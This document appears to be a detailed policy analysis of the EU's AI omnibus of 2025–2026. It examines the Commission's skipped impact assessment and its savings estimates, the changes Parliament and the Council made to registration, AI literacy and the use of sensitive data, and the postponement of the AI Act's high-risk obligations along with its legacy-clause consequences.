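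Pressure for a delay had meanwhile grown. In September Mario Draghi, whose report had prompted much of the simplification drive, said the high-risk rules should wait until the EU better understood their drawbacks. In October the AI industry group EAIF asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025). It argued that companies would need at least a year to put the standards into practice, and that start-ups and small firms could not do so in time.

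After the July refusal, many member states missed the 2 August deadline to name their supervisory authorities, and CEN and CENELEC missed the 31 August deadline for the standards. The European Commission gave both delays as reasons for the bill. They are good reasons for it to change its mind, although it had been clear since April that the standards would be late.

Under the proposal of 19 November, the high-risk duties would apply to providers of Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and to providers of Annex I systems after 12 months. If the Commission did not confirm this in time, the duties would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Commission's press announcement, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), put the delay at up to 16 months.

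American technology companies also lobbied on the package. Google and Meta were "highly involved", according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a think tank paper that criticises both digital bills. The paper relies on Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and found that the proposals closely matched what big technology companies had asked for. This match is weak evidence that the companies influenced the delay, because European companies and at least one government also wanted the delay. Some large companies, many of them non-European, also wanted the Commission to revise the threshold at which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, but the Commission did not propose this.

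The Jacques Delors Centre adds that Meta's representatives had reportedly met members of Parliament's right-wing groups 38 times by January 2026. Those members could influence the later votes on the bill but did not draft it.

### "Technical in nature"

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justifies skipping an impact assessment by saying that the amendments were "technical in nature" and would help to implement rules that politicians had already agreed. The Commission saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It could instead have called the bill urgent, since its impact assessments take just over a year on average and it had eight and a half months until 2 August 2026.

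This limits the effect of the reforms that followed the Ombudsman's inquiry, because even a strict definition of urgency does not restrain the Commission when its reason for skipping an impact assessment is that it had no options to compare.

Parts of the bill fit the description. The bill added a list of codes for classifying the bodies that check AI systems before sale, let those bodies apply for approval through a single procedure, and adjusted an aviation law so that the AI requirements could work with it. These changes did not need an impact assessment.

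The delay is another matter, because the Commission had several ways to deal with the missing standards:

- **A movable date**, tied to the standards and other tools. The Commission chose this, with a final deadline.
- **A fixed date.** The Council and Parliament's committees both preferred this in March 2026, as did the technology trade group CCIA Europe.
- **A shorter delay.** Businesses that wanted a full postponement suggested anything from 6 to 24 months.
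- **A grace period.** The duties would start on time, but companies would face no penalties, generally for a year.
- **Interim guidance.** The Commission could have kept the date and helped companies to comply without finished standards.
- **No delay**, which most NGOs wanted.

With a movable date, the rules start sooner if the standards arrive early. If the Commission had confirmed at the end of 2026 that everything was ready, the Annex III duties would have started around the end of June 2027, five months before the fixed date, but companies would have had only six months' notice of the exact date. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it does not move if the standards arrive early or slip again. An impact assessment is meant to compare such trade-offs.

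Commission staff listed several of these options in an annex to their analysis that summarised what businesses had asked for. The Commission's best defence is that some delay was unavoidable and that Parliament and Council would settle the details anyway. That may be true, but it means the Commission had a choice and thought it was easy or not very important.

The bill also seems to have done more than implement what politicians had already agreed. Since February 2025 the AI Act had required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood those systems well enough, a duty known as AI literacy. The Commission had not proposed this duty in 2021. Parliament and Council added it during their negotiations, and the Commission now wanted to replace it with a duty on itself and member states to encourage AI literacy training. This would reverse a political decision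 that was less than two years old.

The bill would also have ended providers' duty to register, in a public EU database, the systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. It would have allowed providers and deployers of any AI system, not just high-risk ones, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. The Commission could have chosen a narrower change in both cases, as the Council later did by keeping registration in a simpler form and setting a stricter test for using the data.

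In a resolution of 11 September 2025, which Niestadt cites, Parliament had already urged the Commission to prepare impact assessments for all legislative proposals.

### Whom the Commission consulted

The Commission consulted far more people on the AI bill than on the 2024 farm bill. It also published its supporting analysis on the same day as the proposal, a practice the Ombudsman later recommended.

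In spring 2025 the Commission ran three public consultations, on AI, cybersecurity and data, which drew 718 responses. The AI questionnaire was mainly meant to inform a strategy for spreading the use of AI, but it also asked about problems with the AI Act. Of its 230 responses, 131 came from companies and business associations, 14 from NGOs, three from trade unions and one from a consumer organisation. AI developers most often named the lack of standards, guidance and other tools as their main obstacle.

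The Commission held a call for evidence on the omnibus itself from 16 September to 14 October. It received 513 responses according to the proposal, or 512 according to Commission staff. Companies and business associations sent 63% of them, and NGOs sent 9%. Almost four in five responses included an attachment, often a long position paper. The Commission adopted both digital bills five weeks after the call closed.

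Niestadt calls these consultations "quite brief". They also came too early for comments on the actual changes. According to the briefing, the call mentioned applying the AI Act smoothly, the needs of small mid-caps and the Act's overlap with other laws. Many people wrote in to support or oppose a delay, but they had no draft of the movable date to criticise.

Between September and mid-October the Commission also surveyed small firms through a business support network. It received 106 responses, a third of them from Greece and three from companies with more than 750 employees. When asked what would most reduce the burden of the AI Act, 33% of respondents chose templates and toolkits, 27% free advice from a contact point and 23% staff training. The Commission noted that large companies tended to ask for changes to the law, while small firms put more emphasis on help applying it. This suggests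 that interim guidance was a more serious option than the Commission implied when it exempted the bill from an impact assessment.

On 16 September, the day the call for evidence opened, officials held a "reality check" on the AI Act, a two-and-a-half-hour online meeting with ten business participants and two civil society organisations. The Commission also held what it called "a large number" of bilateral meetings in 2025 and discussed its plans with member states in June and September.

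All this gave the Commission plenty of evidence that companies had a problem, but much less about whether its solution was the right one. Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed a delay, partly because it could discourage companies that were about to invest in compliance. Commission staff recorded this objection but did not return to it when they estimated the bill's effects.

### How staff calculated the savings

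Those estimates are in a staff working document, SWD(2025) 836, which covers both digital bills. Its chapter on AI is 15 pages long. The staff acknowledged that they had no reliable figures for the cost of complying with the AI Act, since most of it did not yet apply. They combined the Act's 2021 impact assessment with Eurostat data, a survey and a number of assumptions, and arrived at savings of €297 million to €433 million a year:

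| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Postpone the high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Move some supervision to the Commission's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
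| End registration of systems that providers consider exempt | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

The savings for businesses count towards the Commission's advertised €5 billion, a cumulative total for both digital bills up to 2029. Much of that comes from the data omnibus, including an estimated €820 million a year from fewer cookie banners.

AI literacy accounts for between half and three quarters of the AI bill's savings, so the total depends heavily on the figure of €1,000 per company, which the staff assumed rather than measured. In their survey, 36% of respondents put their extra annual cost at up to €10,000, and others put it higher. The staff assumed an average of "up to" €1,000 because large companies were over-represented and many firms would train their employees anyway. They then used this maximum for both the low and the high estimates of total savings. If the real average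 was €500, the bill would save €111 million less.

Parliament and Council also altered the proposed literacy change. In March 2026, Parliament's committees wanted companies to keep a softer duty to support their staff's AI literacy. Companies that still have to do something about training will not save the full amount. Without the literacy item, the estimate falls to between €74 million and €210 million. The Commission's total therefore estimates the saving from its proposal, not from the adopted law.

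The estimate for the delay is also weak. Staff asked companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early, how much more compliance would cost without standards. The survey had 44 respondents, almost half of them with more than 750 employees, and they could skip sections. The percentages reported for this question fit either 15 or 30 answers:

- 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%;
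- 13% expected a rise of 50–80%;
- 27% expected a rise of 20–50%;
- the other 40% could not give a figure.

The staff concluded that costs would rise by 34% on average. They did not show the calculation, but they would get exactly 34% by counting the first group as 80%, using the midpoint for the next two and assuming no increase for the companies that gave no figure. Without those companies, the average is 57%, so this part of the estimate may be too low.

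The staff may have overstated the saving by listing it as recurring, because the extra cost would disappear once companies had standards to follow. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards in late 2026, so some providers might have faced the extra cost for only a few months.

The underlying compliance costs are just as uncertain. The 2021 impact assessment estimated a maximum of about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus up to €7,500 for verification. At the reality check, a business association estimated €100,000 for each high-risk project. If the association's estimate is closer, the delay saves companies far more than the Commission claimed.

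The figure for small mid-caps is also wrong. The staff started with 38,000 such companies, of which 41% use AI. They assumed that a third of these also develop it and that the high-risk rules affect a tenth of those developers. That gives about 520 companies, not the published 1,250. Leaving out the 41% gives a number close to the published one. The error amounts to less than €1.5 million a year, so it hardly affects the total. But the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had no chance to catch it, because it had no impact assessment to review.

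The Jacques Delors Centre objects that the Commission calculated savings without considering any costs. This is slightly too harsh, because Commission staff did subtract the extra AI Office posts from the posts that national authorities would save. The criticism is otherwise fair, since the calculation omits, for example, the money companies had already spent preparing for August 2026 and the changes they might have to make to their plans.

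Registration is the clearest case. The Commission wanted to remove a registration requirement, which would save each company an estimated €100, or less than €150,000 a year across the EU. Authorities and the public would lose a list of the systems whose providers had exempted themselves from the high-risk rules. An authority would then have to find these systems some other way before it could check whether the exemption was justified. The staff counted the hours companies would save but left out this extra work for authorities, and a fairly small number of officials' hours would cancel out the saving.

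### What the delay could cost other people

The Commission's staff did not estimate the harm that people might suffer because the high-risk rules started later. They also did not count the full saving to companies. The staff's figures show that, with standards in place, the duties would cost providers €200 million to €600 million a year, which providers would not have to spend during a delay. To present that saving as a benefit, the staff would have had to assess what job applicants, borrowers and patients would have gained from the spending.

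The proposal and the staff analysis, published together, also differ on fundamental rights. In the proposal, the Commission wrote that it did not expect the bill to change the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the same systems would face the same requirements. In the analysis, its staff acknowledged that the new timetable "could delay the attainment of the positive effects" on those rights.

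The staff are right, because a rule against biased training data does not protect someone who applies for a job before the rule takes effect. The proposal's argument covers what the law requires but not when those requirements start. It also leaves out the legacy clause, under which a later start can leave more systems permanently outside the rules.

The Commission's staff were inconsistent about the effects of the delay. They wrote that it could slightly postpone the AI Act's benefits to society, such as less unintended discrimination. But they expected no change in safety, for the same reason that the proposal gives on fundamental rights. A later start affects safety in the same way as those other benefits, for example when an AI component is used in a lift or a medical device.

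The staff accepted that the delay could affect people's rights but concluded, in a few sentences, that it was proportionate. They argued that without a postponement, the rules might "practically not be feasible or extremely costly" to apply, which would restrict companies' freedom to conduct a business.

Commission staff compared their proposal only with no postponement. That comparison may justify a delay, since rules that few companies know how to follow may not protect people very well, and other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, continue to apply in the meantime. But it can't justify a delay of up to 16 months over one of six or nine.

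Commission staff probably could not have estimated the harm precisely, because nobody knew how many high-risk systems were in use or how often they made damaging mistakes. But the staff's own assumptions imply that about 7,400 companies provide high-risk systems, and they multiplied rough numbers like this one to calculate savings. They could have made a similarly rough estimate for the people affected, or at least described which uses carried the greatest risk during the delay. A year without the rules may matter more in policing or asylum decisions than in marking school tests.

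The Commission could also have tested the option of starting some of the deployers' duties on time rather than delaying every duty, although this might have proved impractical. Providers need standards to know how accurate or robust a system should be. An employer needs them much less to put a competent person in charge of a hiring tool, although that person still depends on the provider's instructions.

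The Commission may not have better evidence for years. On the day it proposed the bill, it opened a consultation for a "fitness check" of how its digital laws work together, and it plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029. By then, it may have little more than a year of experience with the Annex III duties, rather than the at least two years it would have had under the original timetable.

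## What Parliament and the Council checked and changed in eight months

The Commission had not assessed the AI omnibus properly, so Parliament and the Council had to. They had to finish by 2 August 2026, when the Annex III duties would otherwise start. They kept weaker versions of two safeguards that the Commission had wanted to remove, and put stricter limits on the use of sensitive data. But they did little to find out how the delay would harm the people the AI Act protects.

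### From proposal to law

Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, circulated a first compromise text on 23 January, two months after the Commission's proposal. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the comments that officials from 21 member states made on a second version during an eight-day written consultation in February. Officials discussed a third version on 9 March, and the Council adopted its position on 13 March.

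In Parliament, the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties handled the bill jointly. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the work. Their draft report came out on 9 February, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The committees adopted the report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March.

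By mid-April the negotiators had agreed mainly on technical details (Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*). They failed to reach a compromise at the second trilogue and scheduled another for 6 May (Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*). They reached a deal on 7 May, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament). More than a quarter of those voting abstained, compared with 7% in the committees three months earlier. The Council approved the deal on 29 June. The two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

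Every stage was much faster than for the AI Act itself:

| Stage | AI Act | AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to Council position | About 20 months | Under 4 months |
| Proposal to Parliament's position | About 26 months | Just over 4 months |
| Parliament's position to deal | About 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Deal to signature | About 6 months | 2 months |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Act was a new law and the omnibus only amends it. But the final omnibus makes 43 numbered changes, some several pages long. The second bill in Omnibus I, which also amended existing laws, took a year.

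The August deadline explains much of the hurry. After the deal in May, Parliament announced that it and the Council intended to adopt the law before 2 August (European Parliament). The law was published 78 days after the deal and entered into force six days before the deadline. At that pace, a deal reached a week later would have come too late. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, but Parliament and the Council shortened this to three days "as a matter of urgency".

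If the talks had failed, companies would have had to meet the Annex III duties without the standards they were waiting for. Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone those duties, so neither could easily hold out for long over the rest of the bill.

The Council also gave the bill to its Antici Group on simplification, a group of diplomats that handles the omnibus bills, instead of the telecommunications working party that had negotiated the AI Act. These diplomats can probably reach deals faster because they work on one omnibus after another, but they depend on specialists in their national ministries for knowledge of AI. The Council marked its negotiating papers for limited distribution, which made it harder for outsiders to comment on each new version.

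### Who examined the bill

The most detailed outside review came from the EU's data protection bodies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Commission consulted them on 25 November 2025, and they adopted a joint opinion on 20 January 2026.

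In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the two data protection bodies supported the bill's general aim and accepted that some reasons for a delay were "at least partially objective". But they opposed deleting the registration duty and releasing companies from the AI literacy duty, and wanted tighter limits on the use of sensitive data. They also asked whether some high-risk duties, such as those on transparency, could start on time.

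The opinion could not replace an impact assessment. The two bodies chose to cover only the points that mattered most for personal data and did not estimate costs or compare different lengths of delay.

Other official advice came late. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, adopted its opinion on 18 March, five days after the Council had settled its position and on the day Parliament's committees voted. It broadly supported the bill but objected to letting providers decide that a system was not high-risk without disclosing that decision. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, adopted its opinion on 7 May, the day of the deal.

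Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions called on it to stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act. In February 2026 they wrote again, specifically about registration. According to Niestadt, the consumer organisation BEUC and the doctors' association CPME objected to the changes on registration, AI literacy and sensitive data. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the changes on registration and AI literacy and wanted a longer delay.

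Parliament commissioned its own impact assessment for the migrant smuggling bills but does not seem to have done so here. Niestadt points out in a briefing for members that the Commission had not made one, but mentions no replacement. Such a study would have been hard to finish in the four months before Parliament adopted its position, though even a short one could have compared a few lengths of delay.

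### Registration, AI literacy and sensitive data

Most of the criticism concerned three safeguards. The table compares the proposal and the final law with the positions of the Council and Parliament's committees. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) summarises those positions.

| | Commission's proposal | Parliament's committees | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
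| **Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk** | Abolish | Keep, but simplify | Keep, but simplify | Kept, with less information |
| **AI literacy** | Replace companies' duty with one for the Commission and member states | Companies must support their staff's AI literacy | Largely as proposed | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any particular level |
| **Sensitive data for correcting bias** | Allow for all AI systems where "necessary" | Allow, with reworded conditions | Allow only where "strictly necessary" | Allowed for all AI systems, but only where "strictly necessary" |

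Registration matters most when a provider exempts a system by mistake. If software that sorts job applications does more than the narrow procedural task its provider claims, it should meet all the high-risk requirements. The public database lets authorities find such systems and check the provider's reasoning, and employers can consult it before they buy.

The EDPB and EDPS warned in their joint opinion (2026) that without a duty to register, providers would have an incentive to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny". Cyprus restored the duty in its first compromise text, three days after the opinion and before the campaigners' February letter. Parliament's committees also kept it.

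Under the final law, providers no longer have to summarise on the form why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or list the member states where it is available. They still have to describe what the system is for and name the legal condition that exempts it. A company might therefore write that its software performs "a narrow procedural task" without explaining why it thinks so.

Removing the provider's grounds from the database is a real loss, because public access to them was the first benefit of registration that the EDPB and EDPS named. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but they first have to decide which systems look suspicious, and the database will no longer show which ones are on sale in their country. Abolishing registration altogether would have saved each company only about €100, so leaving out two items can hardly save much.

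AI literacy among staff also protects the people their decisions affect. A recruiter who doesn't understand how a ranking tool works may trust it too much and reject good candidates. Under the original duty, companies had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy.

The Council largely accepted the Commission's plan to release companies from the AI literacy duty, but Parliament's committees wanted to soften the duty instead, and their version prevailed. Companies must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, taking into account what their staff already know and whom the system affects. The Commission and member states must help them, and a board of national AI authorities will recommend common objectives.

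The new wording no longer states the result companies were supposed to aim for. Under the old rule, an authority could at least ask whether staff knew enough. Now a company can point to a short online course and argue that it has taken measures. The old duty was also vague, so it is hard to tell how much protection it gave in practice.

Weakening the AI literacy duty matters more because the omnibus also postponed until December 2027 employers' duty to put competent people in charge of Annex III systems. Until then, the literacy duty is one of the few rules in the AI Act that concern the competence of the people using a hiring tool.

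To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company may need to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process such sensitive data, because it can be leaked or misused, but the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use it where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

The Commission proposed to extend this exception to all AI systems and lower the test to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle, because systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too. But they wanted the stricter test restored, and pointed out that the Commission had given no examples of non-high-risk systems that would need the data.

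The Council acted on both points. In its first compromise text, Cyprus restored "strictly necessary" and described this and related changes as "aligned with the opinion of EDPS/EDPB" (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026)). By March it had added examples, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). The final law mentions software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could limit some groups' access to public services.

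A company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, record why it needed the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The EDPB and EDPS had gone further and asked that the risk be "sufficiently serious" to justify using the data.

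Even so, many more companies may now process data on people's health or ethnicity. They decide for themselves whether this is strictly necessary, and an authority might not learn of a bad decision until after it has caused harm. Companies can already use the exception, but the duty to look for bias in high-risk systems has been postponed. The legislators chose this timing so that providers could prepare. For now, the people whose data is used this way have to rely on companies to check for bias voluntarily.

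### Smaller companies and the AI Office

The omnibus also extends some of the AI Act's concessions for small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps. They may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and their quality management systems may be proportionate to their size. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million. The lower maximum does not apply to fines for banned practices.

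Parliament added that the concessions for small mid-caps should apply "where appropriate" and preserve the Act's level of protection, according to the negotiating table of the European Parliament and Council. This wording appears only in the recitals, which explain the law but don't impose duties. The Commission's staff expected the high-risk rules to affect at most 1,250 small mid-caps, so the concessions probably matter much less than the delay.

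The omnibus strengthens enforcement in one area. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises systems built on those models when the same company or corporate group develops both. It also now supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company that offers a chatbot across the EU on its own model will therefore deal mainly with one authority instead of 27.

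National authorities keep control of several sensitive areas, including AI in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control and the courts. The Council added most of these exceptions during the negotiations. National authorities can also ask the AI Office to investigate a system it supervises, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act.

The Commission had wanted to leave much of the detail on the AI Office's powers to a later implementing act, which the Commission itself would adopt. The Council wrote the powers into the law instead. The AI Office can inspect business premises, demand access to AI systems and impose fines, and a company can challenge its decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it.

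This was useful scrutiny, because powers to enter and seal a company's offices belong in a law that elected politicians have debated. The AI Office may not be able to use these powers, because the law entitles it to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget negotiations.

### How much scrutiny the bill received

Parliament and the Council arguably supplied much of the scrutiny that the Commission had skipped. They had deepened the Commission's cuts in Omnibus I, but here they reversed or softened several of its cuts. The Council restored registration within ten weeks of the proposal and rewrote the AI Office's powers in far more detail than the Commission had. It also followed the EDPB and EDPS on smaller points, such as protecting the existing powers of authorities that enforce fundamental rights.

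The less flattering reading is that Parliament and the Council mostly fixed problems that well-organised outsiders had noticed in time. The data protection bodies had raised all three safeguards in the table by 20 January, and consumer groups, doctors and campaigners took up some or all of them. Legislators paid much less attention to costs that no organisation had worked out. They also added their own rules, for example on machinery and sexual deepfakes, and those had no impact assessment either.

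Both readings are partly right. Anyone who read the proposal closely could see that providers would have less to fear from wrongly exempting themselves, and that "necessary" is a weaker test than "strictly necessary". Parliament and the Council handled such problems fairly well in the little time they had. But nobody could tell from the text how many people a longer delay would leave unprotected, or which duties companies could meet without standards. The EDPB and EDPS had asked about the second point, but the legislators still postponed the whole block of duties, including those on transparency.

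## The postponement of the high-risk obligations

The AI omnibus postpones three sections of Chapter III of the AI Act. They contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies and public bodies that supply or use them. Some of these duties involve little engineering. For example, an employer must tell its workers before using a high-risk system at work, and a bank must assess how a credit-scoring system could affect people's rights before first using it.

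### From a movable date to a fixed one

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk obligations would have started to apply after the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply. That support could be harmonised standards, guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission may write itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. For Annex III systems, the obligations would have applied six months after the decision, and no later than 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, they would have applied 12 months after the decision, and no later than 2 August 2028.

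A decision on 1 March 2027 would have started the Annex III duties on 1 September 2027 and the Annex I duties on 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 could not have brought the Annex III duties forward, and one after 2 August 2027 could not have brought either set forward.

Parliament and the Council dropped the decision and kept only the final dates, mainly because they wanted predictability. Six months is short notice for a company that has to redesign a product. The law firm Travers Smith's briefing *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026) credited the May deal on fixed dates with bringing "some much-needed certainty" after the talks had almost broken down in late April.

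The fixed dates also took a good deal of power away from the Commission. Without them, it would have decided on its own when the Act's central duties began, based on whether companies had enough help, which is a matter of opinion. Under pressure from industry, it could have delayed that decision. Companies whose experts help draft the standards would also have had a reason to work slowly, at least until the final dates came close. Now only Parliament and the Council can change the dates, although the Commission can still propose a change.

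Fixed dates provide certainty, but the duties now start on the latest dates the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready sooner. The extra delay is probably small. In October 2026 most of the standards were still drafts, so the Commission could hardly have confirmed before 2027 that everything was in place. A movable date might have brought the Annex III duties forward by a few months at best.

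However, a fixed date does nothing to ensure that the standards are ready on time. In recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus as published in the Official Journal, Parliament and the Council ask the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but this request is not binding. The law does set deadlines for two pieces of guidance. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must explain how manufacturers can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product law. By 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties start, it must publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. This guidance will include a voluntary template, whereas the original Act had required a binding one by February 2026.

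### The new calendar

The omnibus changed several other dates as well:

| Duty | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |
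| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content by newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority supervises companies while they develop and test AI systems. Member states originally had to open their sandboxes on the day the Annex III duties began, which was too late to help anyone prepare. They must now open them four months before the duties begin, which still leaves companies little time to test a system and then change it.

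Under the marking duty, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. An image generator launched in June 2026 had until 2 December to add these marks, while one launched in September needed them from the first day. The final grace period runs from 2 August to 2 December. Recital 38 gives its length as four months, although some summaries of the deal give three. The Commission had proposed six months.

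Much of the AI Act already applies, including the bans, the AI literacy duty and the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. A voluntary code sets out practical steps for labelling, as described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

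A job applicant has a right to know that the recruiter's chatbot is a machine. But the rules requiring the ranking software behind it to be accurate, tested for bias and open to human correction will not apply for another year.

### Why companies and governments were not ready

Parliament and the Council justified the postponement by citing delays in preparing the standards, setting up the national authorities and making the arrangements for assessing systems. These delays do not affect all high-risk systems in the same way.

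The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. When CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and set an unrealistic new deadline of August. The AI Act also allowed the Commission to write common specifications itself once the standards bodies had missed a deadline. A provider who follows these gets the same presumption of compliance as one who follows a harmonised standard. Writing them would have taken time and expertise that the Commission may not have had. Recital 40 lists the common specifications among the things that were late, although only the Commission could have adopted them.

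Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, thinks the debate blames the standards too much. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she points out that standards are voluntary and the Act can apply without them. It can't work without national authorities to enforce it, so she considers the member states' delays "an even more substantial factor".

She is right about the law, but a missing authority is a weaker excuse for a company than a missing standard. A provider can test its software for bias and write its documentation without a regulator, though if a country has no authority, nobody is likely to check that it has done so. Postponing the obligations for this reason also spares governments the consequences of missing their own deadline.

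The shortage of independent assessment bodies, known as "notified bodies", mainly affects products and biometrics. Annex I systems need an independent check whether or not standards are available. Most providers of Annex III systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications, and must otherwise use a notified body. Late standards would therefore have sent more biometric providers to notified bodies that were already scarce.

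Few notified bodies could yet assess a product under both the AI Act and its own sector's law in September 2026, according to legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo's Verfassungsblog essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The omnibus tries to reduce the work by letting one body carry out a combined assessment, but Raposo notes that this helps only if enough bodies have the necessary expertise and official approval.

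### The standards in late 2026

The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It deals with how a company organises itself, including who is responsible for what and how it controls changes to its products. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to comply with Article 17, but the core requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, and in October none of those articles had a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it claims that "This standard changes everything". The European Parliamentary Research Service described all the other standards as still under development. These include the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity,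 according to Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list.

Standards may also settle less than companies hope. *AI Risk Management*, from the German standards institute DIN, describes the draft risk management standard, which requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. A company waiting to learn how many qualified applicants its hiring tool may wrongly reject will probably still have to set that limit itself and defend it.

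The timetable is tight even with the delay. EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to legal effect. If CEN and CENELEC finished every other standard by the end of December 2026, as they had planned, and the Commission reviewed them at the same speed, companies would have them in late March 2027. That would leave about eight months before the Annex III duties start, less than the year that the industry group EAIF said companies need. Companies can start earlier from the drafts, some of which are on sale, but they may have to redo part of the work.

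If the remaining standards are not ready until well into 2027, companies will be able to repeat the argument that led to the first delay. Parliament and the Council seem to have foreseen this, since recital 40 mentions the need "to avoid further delays".

People outside the drafting committees also find it hard to follow the work. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Transparency matters here because the committees will work out what the terms that Parliament and the Council left open mean in practice.

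The Commission was also late with its own work. The AI Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, with practical examples. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, reported that the guidelines were still only a draft in June. A company unsure whether the rules covered it would have had less than two months to find out before the original start date.

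### How a later start exempts some systems indefinitely

Under the legacy clause, the obligations do not apply to older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, so the seemingly temporary delay is a lasting exemption for some of them.

Suppose a company sells the first copy of a new hiring tool to one employer in October 2027, before the Annex III duties start on 2 December. It keeps selling the tool through 2032 without significantly changing its design. Under recital 39, a single unit lawfully sold before the start date exempts every later unit of the same "type and model". A copy sold in 2032 therefore needs no risk management process, documentation under the Act or conformity assessment.

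The exemption also covers the employers who use the tool, because the clause applies to all "operators" of a system, not just its provider. An employer who buys a copy in 2032 has no duty under the high-risk rules to put a competent person in charge of it. If a competitor launches an identical tool on 3 December 2027, the competitor and its customers have to meet all the duties.

Under the original timetable, the duties would have applied to the tool launched in October 2027 from its first copy, because the cut-off was 2 August 2026, 14 months earlier. The omnibus moves the cut-off along with the start date, so any Annex III system launched in the 16 months between the old and new cut-offs can stay outside the rules as long as its design remains essentially the same.

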